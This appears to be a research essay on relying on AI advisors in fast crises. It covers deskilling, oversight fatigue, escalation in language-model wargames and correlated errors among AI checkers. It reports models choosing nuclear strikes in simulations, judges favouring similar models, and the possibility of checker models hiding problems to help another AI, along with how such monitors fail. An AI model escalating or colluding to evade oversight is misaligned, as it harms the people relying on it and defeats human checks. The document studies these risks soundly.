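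Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. Their hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and unaided detection held steady or improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that only one centre took part and that the team included developers of the software. Ordinary improvement over the three years could also have hidden some loss of skill. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of lost medical skill only in the Polish study.

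Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when working alone, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while AI was running. If so, the doctors became less attentive, and their attention may return within weeks. It would take much longer to learn a skill they had never acquired or to rebuild one they had not used for years.

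### Learning with AI, and the Go players who improved

Controlled experiments on learning give clearer results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when they check an AI system's work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference.

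Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. These groups were tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, keener learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

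*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes experiments outside medicine with similar results. In high school mathematics, a standard chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without harming exam results. After three months with AI, senior patent lawyers did better than a control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but their scores spread towards both extremes; AI may have taught some of them and done the work for others. Call-centre staff kept part of their gain when their AI assistant broke down, and still handled chats faster than before they had it.

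The strongest evidence that AI can improve human skill comes from the board game Go, in which a computer program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality of their decisions had been roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports a causal link. Players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

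Go players study with AI but play their matches without it, so they still do all the work that maintains their skill. An official who asks an AI advisor for a recommendation and acts on it gets no such practice. Even with their practice, Go players have not caught up with AI. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts who will win, while one version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one in 1,600 games against that version. People can become more skilled by studying with AI and still be unable to judge its best moves.

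### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate a process because people are slow and make mistakes, but leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. People struggle to stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong, and their manual skills fade for lack of use, with a more reliable machine giving them even less practice. The machine also handles the routine cases, so the operator steps in only for the unusual ones, which require the most skill.

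*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. The authors argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, records and requests faster than anyone can read them, and after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers start to assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes, and that code is correct once it passes its tests.

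Mitchell and colleagues also propose a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train the next version of a system. A tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training rewards that style, even if nobody intends it to, and the next version is harder to review properly. But the loop is a hypothesis, and much of the evidence for the wider argument comes from people who used AI to do a task rather than people who supervised it.

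Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to read, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. This one matters most for the delegation trap, since people who have good grounds for trusting an advisor lose less by being unable to check it. But they need skilled evaluators to establish those grounds.

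### A simple model of skill and delegation

A small model shows how these effects could add up. Let s be a team's skill, from 0 to 1, and d the share of its work that it delegates to AI. Skill fades at rate a on the delegated share and recovers at rate r on the rest:

change in s = r(1 − d)(1 − s) − a·d·s

Skill stops changing when the two terms are equal, which gives

s = r(1 − d) / (r(1 − d) + a·d)

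If a and r are equal, a team that delegates 90 per cent of its work ends up with 10 per cent of full skill. That figure changes with the ratio of a to r.

| Share delegated | Skill left if a = r/4 | Skill left if a = r | Skill left if a = 4r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 50 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 31 per cent | 10 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 4 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

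The model is only illustrative, because no study has measured a or r. The Polish figures allow a very rough guess at their ratio. AI was on in 53 per cent of the later procedures, and unaided detection fell to 79 per cent of its earlier level. If that fall was entirely a loss of skill, and skill had levelled off within three months, a would be about a quarter of r. But if busier clinics or different patients explain the fall, a could be close to zero. The Norwegian result is consistent with either a low value of a or a quick recovery.

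Shen and Tamkin's experiment does not measure *a*, because the participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose, but it supports the idea that people learn less from work they delegate. The model has no term for what people learn from AI, so it cannot represent people who, like the Go players, become better than anyone was before.

For the ten analysts with 300 options, losing skill could matter as much as losing time. If a check takes twice as long when skill halves, a two-hour check takes 20 hours at 10 per cent of full skill. The team would then have enough working time for only six checks in the 12-hour window, the same number as fully skilled analysts would have time for in 1.2 hours, and no analyst could finish a check alone.

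### How an institution gets stuck

In the equation, if a team stops delegating, its skill slowly returns to 1. With r at 1 a year, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 2.2 years of unaided work. Loss of skill becomes hard to reverse only when it leads to more delegation or slows recovery, and institutions can cause both.

Suppose that a equals r and a ministry delegates half its analysis. Its staff settle at half their former skill. The AI advisor now outperforms them on tasks they used to do better, so managers delegate three-quarters of the work, and skill falls to a quarter. Each decision looks sensible at the time because the managers compare the advisor with their staff's current skill rather than their original skill.

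Cutting posts makes recovery harder. A military command that has gone from 2,000 targeting staff to 20 cannot regain its former capacity by retraining the 20. Experts also teach, so r falls when they leave. If r drops to a tenth of a, a ministry that delegates only half of its work keeps 9 per cent of its skill instead of 50 per cent.

Junior staff may never acquire the skill. Yao cites research on robotic surgery, where the expert controls the instruments from a console and needs less help, so trainees lost much of their chance to learn by taking part. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI. Lawyers who once drafted hundreds themselves may notice a missing clause, but their successors will not have had that practice. Training with AI need not have this effect. In a small Polish study by Orzeszko,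 Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures. However, those trainees still performed the examinations themselves, whereas the lawyer no longer drafts contracts.

An institution can come to depend on an AI advisor to use its records, even if its people stay skilled. An advisor can search millions of unsorted messages, so as long as it works, a ministry that relies on it has little reason to pay for indexes, summaries and files that people can use. Storing the originals is cheap, but keeping them in an order that a person can follow within 12 hours costs more. After a few years, the ministry's analysts may know exactly how to investigate an attack but have no practical way to find the relevant records without the advisor.

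### What it costs to keep people skilled

The usual remedy is regular practice without AI. The World Economic Forum's article compares this to pilots flying without autopilot, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. The colonoscopy studies leave it unclear how much practice is enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their procedures without it, far more than most employers would allow, but their unaided detection fell. Doctors at Okumura's hospital did a similar share without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. Ordinary work without AI may do little to preserve skill unless doctors also find out what they missed.

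If the ten analysts each spend one day a week working without AI, in the model they keep between 20 per cent of full skill (if a = r) and 50 per cent (if a = r/4). The ministry could instead use the same fifth of its staff time to have two analysts always work without AI, as a parallel human team. If a = r, average skill across the ten is the same, but the two specialists keep all of theirs. In a 12-hour window, ten analysts at 20 per cent skill each take ten hours per check and complete ten checks in total. The two specialists complete twelve and have their first results after two hours.

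With a parallel team, the other eight analysts lose their skill entirely, and losing one of the two specialists to illness or a better job halves the ministry's capacity to check. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation mainly to reduce fatigue. It would also spread the knowledge, but each newcomer would need months or years to relearn the work. A ministry could rotate one post at a time so that an experienced analyst is always there to teach.

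People can also learn while they use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who left everything to the assistant took 19.5 minutes on average. The three groups that asked for explanations or concepts took 22 to 24 minutes, which is 13 to 23 per cent longer, and scored 65 per cent or more on the quiz. That is a modest amount of extra time for understanding. But that assistant was a chatbot helping with short exercises. When an agent does a week's work in an hour, a person could need many times longer than that hour to read enough to understand it.

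An organisation needs to know whether its chosen remedy works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Such tests cost little and do not slow anyone down during a crisis, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse the data to monitor staff.

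A competitor in a hurry will still be tempted to skip the practice. A rival that assigns all ten of its analysts to AI-assisted work has a quarter more staff time for that work than a ministry that holds two of its ten back to practise. If speed matters only in rare windows, the ministry can practise between them, so it pays for the practice in salaries but is no slower when a window opens. In a contest that never pauses, it falls a little further behind every week and sees no benefit until the advisor makes a mistake that only a skilled person would notice.

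## AI models and human experts in simulated international crises

Even skilled people struggle to notice mistakes in strategic advice, because in most international crises nobody knows which response would have been best. Premise 3 is that AI advisors are fast enough to use a short window, but fast advice doesn't help if it makes the crisis worse. Researchers have had language models act out invented crises to see what advice they might give. Other researchers have tested how people react when a machine's advice contradicts their own view.

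### Eight nations and an escalation score

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put one language model in charge of eight invented nations. For each nation, the model read about the world and the previous days' events, wrote a short private assessment, and chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, ranging from disarmament to a nuclear attack. It could also send messages. A second model then described the consequences. Each simulation lasted 14 days and started either in peace, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models and ran ten simulations from each starting point.

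They sorted the actions into six grades of severity, from de-escalation (grade 1) to nuclear escalation (grade 6). An action of grade x scores

2^x − 4

so the six scores are −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60. A nation that makes one conciliatory move, one show of strength and one non-violent escalation in a day scores −2 + 4 + 12 = 14.

No model's escalation score fell by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days, even from a peaceful start, and every model built up its nations' armed forces. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched nuclear attacks in up to 0.2 per cent of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear attacks in about 7 per cent of its actions. A model's tendency to escalate therefore depends heavily on how developers train it.

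The score adds up actions, so a model can score high without using violence. In simulations that began peacefully, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 per nation per day and Llama 2 averaged 4.4, although only Llama 2 used violence. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions. The share of violent actions is therefore a better guide to danger than the total score. Rivera and colleagues also caution that their instructions gave some nations conflicting goals, which probably affected the results.

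### The same crisis for models and experts

Rivera's simulations had no human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis to people and models. They recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and played advisers to the US president during a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. The teams first recommended when the American ships should open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. They were then told that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice and that it had misfired, causing Chinese casualties, and they had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams in 80 games for each set-up.

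Of the 21 actions available to the teams, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were not more aggressive in every respect. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

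Small changes to the set-up altered the models' choices. Lamparth and colleagues either asked a model for a team's decision directly or had it write out the team's discussion first. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than they were. Adding the president's priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalation, made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. But describing every team member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference.

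Lamparth and colleagues designed the crisis to have no best answer, and they asked the models to imitate human teams rather than recommend what they rated highest, so the results don't show that the models gave worse advice than the experts. The results are relevant to the idea, raised in the dispute over gradual disempowerment, that an organisation could save time by having AI simulate its meetings. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when they were told to argue. A meeting like that is quick, but it leaves out the objections that make meetings useful. The discussions improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to improve them further.

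### A cautious model meets a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models and varied whether the crisis had a deadline, a condition closer to the delegation trap. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne gave each of the 30 available actions a value that the models could not see, from complete surrender (−95) through all-out conventional war (100) and a limited nuclear strike (450) to an attack on the enemy's capital and population (1,000).

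Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table's win counts exclude games between two copies of the same model.

| Model | Average action value, open-ended | Average action value, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
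| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline, while the average choices of the other two models hardly changed. It reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Behind on the last turn of a race for mineral deposits, it reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude's record was much worse with a deadline, largely because GPT-5.2 became more willing to escalate. Claude won all three of their open-ended games but lost all three with a deadline.

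Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the accompanying stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. One of the deadline scenarios told the models that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action, so they may have been responding to that instruction rather than to the deadline. Payne replies that GPT-5.2 changed in the same way across several scenarios. It had also held back in the scenario that called for a first strike during early rounds without an enforced deadline. A real deadline effect is therefore likely, at least for GPT-5.2, but a clean test would run identical scenarios with and without the time limit.

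The deadlines were also set in turns rather than minutes. GPT-5.2 could spend as long on its last move as on its first, so the games did not test how a model acts when it has to hurry. They do show what may happen when no later move can repair a loss, as at the end of a window. A government that tested its AI advisor only in open-ended exercises could be misled about what the advisor would recommend in the last hour.

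The same applies to predictions about a rival AI system. GPT-5.2 had made threats and then backed down, and Claude and Gemini predicted that it would do so again. Gemini raised the possibility that this "crying wolf" hid a real attack, but still forecast only a threat. Their forecasts were wrong in the turns that decided the games. An AI advisor that predicts a rival's behaviour from its past conduct could make the same mistake, and officials with only its forecast would have no warning of it.

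Payne's most alarming totals are harder to interpret. At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, by a count that includes some threats, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. But the rules rewarded escalation by giving territory each turn to the side that took the more extreme action, so refusing to concede may be competent play rather than a sign of what a model would do elsewhere. Payne also had no human players for comparison. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a random "accident" made GPT-5.2's action more extreme than the one it had chosen. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three models soon, and those versions may behave differently.

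### Asking for advice instead of a decision

A model that plays a leader acts on its own choices, whereas officials can question or refuse an AI advisor's recommendation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing models as advisors in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. They asked seven models what states should do in 400 scenarios written by experts, and varied the countries in the main roles to produce 66,473 questions.

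Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to give milder advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Jensen and colleagues stress that such questions often have no correct answer, so their benchmark measures a model's leanings rather than its accuracy. A government that chooses an AI advisor for its speed or price may unknowingly bring that model's leanings into its foreign policy.

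Officials could test an advisor by giving it the same crisis with the countries swapped, with the deadline removed and in different words. If the recommendation changes when nothing relevant has changed, they have found a fault without having to work out the right answer themselves. This weakens premise 4, because the test takes minutes and needs little expertise. The test would miss an advisor that gives the same bad advice every time. A deadline is also sometimes a good reason to change a plan, but officials would at least know that the recommendation depended on the deadline and could ask whether the deadline was real.

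Officials could also read the advisor's reasoning. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words, three times as many as President Kennedy's advisers spoke in the recorded meetings of the Cuban missile crisis. Each side produced roughly 1,200 words per turn, which would take about five minutes to read. If officials had 36 minutes of a 72-minute window to judge advice, they could read seven such assessments. But reading them would not always have revealed what the model was about to do. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then chose restraint anyway.

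### When a machine contradicts a person

How officials use advice matters as much as its quality. Rivera and colleagues worry that people might follow an AI system's proposals with so little thought that the system would in effect be making the decisions. Experiments on automation bias in security decisions suggest that people are often less willing to defer.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which the instructions said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

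Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After adjustment for other factors, the chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 19 per cent among those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent among those in between, and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to see its limits. A broader index, which also counted knowledge and experience of AI, gave a similar curve with a peak of 25 per cent.

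These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the top of the knowledge scale. Switching on AI advice was about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave participants less time and also hid parts of the aircraft, so the results don't show whether time pressure alone makes people rely on AI.

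Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted figures are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets had also been more accurate during practice, so they had more correct answers that wrong advice could lead them to abandon. They switched answers nearly twice as often when the instructions said the source of the advice had been extensively tested, but this information hardly affected the comparison group.

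The cadets' military training may explain the difference, but the experiment does not prove it. The cadets answered in 2025, while the public answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. People who choose a military academy also differ from other students in many ways. Finally, cadets are not yet officers, let alone the senior officials who would handle a contest between AI systems.

Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. That figure is probably too high, because the number of cases is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which participants had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. But rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues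 recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the plane down.

Identifying aircraft silhouettes is very different from making strategic decisions. Participants in these experiments always gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but officials may not have time for this safeguard. The advice was also only a label, whereas a language model can supply a page of persuasive reasons. Both differences suggest that hurried officials would follow bad advice more often than the cadets did. Higher stakes may have the opposite effect, since earlier research cited by Horowitz and Kahn found that people become warier of algorithms as decisions become more serious.

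None of these studies gave people a language model as their advisor in a timed crisis. An experiment could give officials such an advisor and have half of them write down their own plan before seeing the model's. When the model's advice was bad, any difference between the two groups' choices would show how much judgment officials lose by skipping their own analysis. Measuring how many minutes the plan takes to write would show whether officials have time for it when they must decide quickly.

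## Experiments on whether AI models make the same mistakes

Officials who have no time to work out their own plan could ask a second AI system to check the advisor's. AI checkers are fast enough for almost any deadline, and if the second system caught what the first one missed, it would matter less that people cannot check most of an advisor's work (premise 4). But most language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so they may share blind spots. An advisor judging a rival AI system may likewise miss whatever the rival misses, or trust a report because it resembles its own work.

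Two AI systems could fail people together in three ways. Both may miss a problem (shared ignorance), one may rate the other too highly because the two are alike (favour), or one may detect a problem and hide it to help the other (deliberate cooperation).

### What a second checker adds

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10 per cent of threats. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. More generally,

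both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is each checker's miss rate and r is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that always fail together. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4 per cent. The second checker then catches 36 per cent of what the first one missed, instead of 90 per cent.

If 30 of the advisor's 300 options are faulty, one such checker lets three of them through on average. Two independent checkers let through 0.3, and two whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 let through 1.9. The second check is still worth a few minutes of computing time, but officials who assumed the checkers were independent would expect only about a sixth as many faults as actually remain.

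These are averages over all threats. A rival that could try out its plans on copies of both checkers would choose a plan that neither detects. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) similarly argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that military commanders who all use similar AI lose the variety of thinking that helps them recognise deception and surprise.

### Agreement on wrong answers

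Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another set, answered by 349 models and mostly with nine wrong options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. People, like models, choose some wrong options more often than others, so some agreement above the random rate is to be expected.

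More accurate models shared more mistakes. In the 71-model set, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. In the larger set, a shared developer added 7 points and higher accuracy added 5. A government that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

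Later work translates such correlations into a number of independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used a standard formula from survey statistics:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

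Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared mistakes may have been reasonable readings that most people rejected. But even on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

A majority vote can also miss the right answer when one model has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Panels do sometimes help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges of online product data was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every member.

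Forecasting is closer to strategic advice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The models are probably less alike than this figure suggests, since two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. But all three also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. This is more worrying, because three advisors could all tell a government that an attack was more likely than it was.

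Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline used for comparison. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither affects the other and they share no particular flaw. Kohli tried to account for difficulty, measured by disagreement among people, and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The cause makes little difference to officials in a crisis, because hard cases go unchecked if both checkers fail on them.

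A higher correlation between two checkers' mistakes does not always mean more danger. If better training cut each checker's miss rate from 10 to 1 per cent but raised the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of threats that both miss would fall from 6.4 to 0.8 per cent. People would be much safer, even though the second checker would add little.

### Whether judges favour their own kind

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how alike two models are:

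similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. If answers are yes or no, miss rates are equal and only the chosen answers count, the measure equals the correlation in the two-checker calculation. Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of threats would agree on 82 per cent of them by chance. With a correlation of 0.6 they agree on 92.8 per cent, so the measure is (92.8 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.6.

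Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy. One Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of those from one of Meta's Llama models. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

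Shared ignorance could produce much of this apparent loyalty. The judges had no answer key, and a judge that believes a false answer will mark it correct whoever wrote it. In a related pattern, Kim and colleagues found that their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This happens because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer that it thinks is wrong. An advisor weaker than a rival AI system might therefore underestimate the rival without favouring anybody.

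A cleaner test compares answers of equal quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports such a test on 20 models. Eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed no clear bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, models acting as judges ranked their own answers higher than other judges did, and hiding which model had written an answer made little difference. This result is also consistent with shared ignorance, since a model with mistaken information about a treatment may both recommend it and approve of it.

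Models may also share a preference for machine-written text. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models choosing between descriptions of the same products or research papers mostly preferred those written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to those written by people. An advisor with this preference could rank a rival AI system's proposal above a human diplomat's because of its style. Officials could have one system rewrite both proposals in the same style and see whether the ranking changes.

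Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions, and nobody has shown that making two models less alike would make one a fairer judge of the other.

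### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also come to resemble each other when one learns from another's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a liking for an animal, such as cats.
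2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to the animal.
3. They train a "student" model on the numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher starting with the same internal settings. Training adjusts the student's settings to make the numbers it produces more like the teacher's. Because of that shared start, the same adjustments also move the student towards the teacher's other traits.

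Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect is stronger when teacher and student share an origin, but can occur when they don't. When the two were copies of the same small model, 97 per cent of students became more likely to name the animal than any comparison model, typically by 35 percentage points. When they had different starting settings and had read their training data in a different order, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one percentage point.

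Experiments with larger models also suggest that traits pass more readily within a model family than between families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen model trained on these sequences named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama model trained on them did so in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between a Qwen model and one from another family, OLMo. However, other researchers have found that traits pass between families more readily through ordinary text than through numbers.

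Reading the training data may not reveal the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, and 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in one group of models. In those models, the signal was mostly how often each number appeared, which a reviewer reading one sequence at a time would not notice.

A liking for cats is harmless, and these experiments do not show that a disposition to help a rival AI system could spread in this way. But developers often train models on other models' output. If an advisor and a rival were built from the same model, the advisor may have inherited the trait that officials want it to detect. Officials would need to know which models an advisor was built from and which models' output it was trained on, and they can find this out long before they have to act.

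### Signs of deliberate cooperation

Models can share an inherited trait without having decided to cooperate. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity might help AI agents scheme together, but they did not test this. Very different systems could also cooperate if they found a way to bargain, so buying from several developers does not protect against this.

The three problems call for different tests. Officials can detect shared ignorance by giving both systems problems with known answers. They can detect favouritism by changing the stated author of a plan but not the plan itself. A cooperating advisor could pass both tests and mislead people only when it mattered. Officials could make cooperation harder by preventing the checker from communicating with the advisor or the rival, and by mixing real cases with invented ones so that the checker cannot tell which are real.

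### Looking for a more independent checker

Two further studies compare AI models with people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) covers detecting faked images in legal evidence. The table applies the measured correlations to two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of threats, although the original tasks were different and most had higher error rates.

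| Pair of checkers | Source | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checkers | Assumed | 0 | 1 per cent |
| A person and an AI model, faked images | *Can You Trust What You See?* | 0.26 to 0.34 | 3.3 to 4.1 per cent |
| AI models from different families, product data | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1 per cent |
| Three people and an AI model, safety tasks | Shi and colleagues | 0.41 | 4.7 per cent |
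| AI models from the same family, product data | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet and Gemini, safety tasks | Shi and colleagues | 0.60 | 6.4 per cent |
| Two AI models, faked images | *Can You Trust What You See?* | 0.66 to 0.84 | 6.9 to 8.6 per cent |

Using models from different developers helped with the product data, but it is unreliable. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Measuring how models differ and choosing accordingly works better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, replaced one or two of the most accurate members of small panels with weaker models that made different mistakes. This made the panels 25 to 56 per cent more diverse by the paper's measure, and slightly more accurate.

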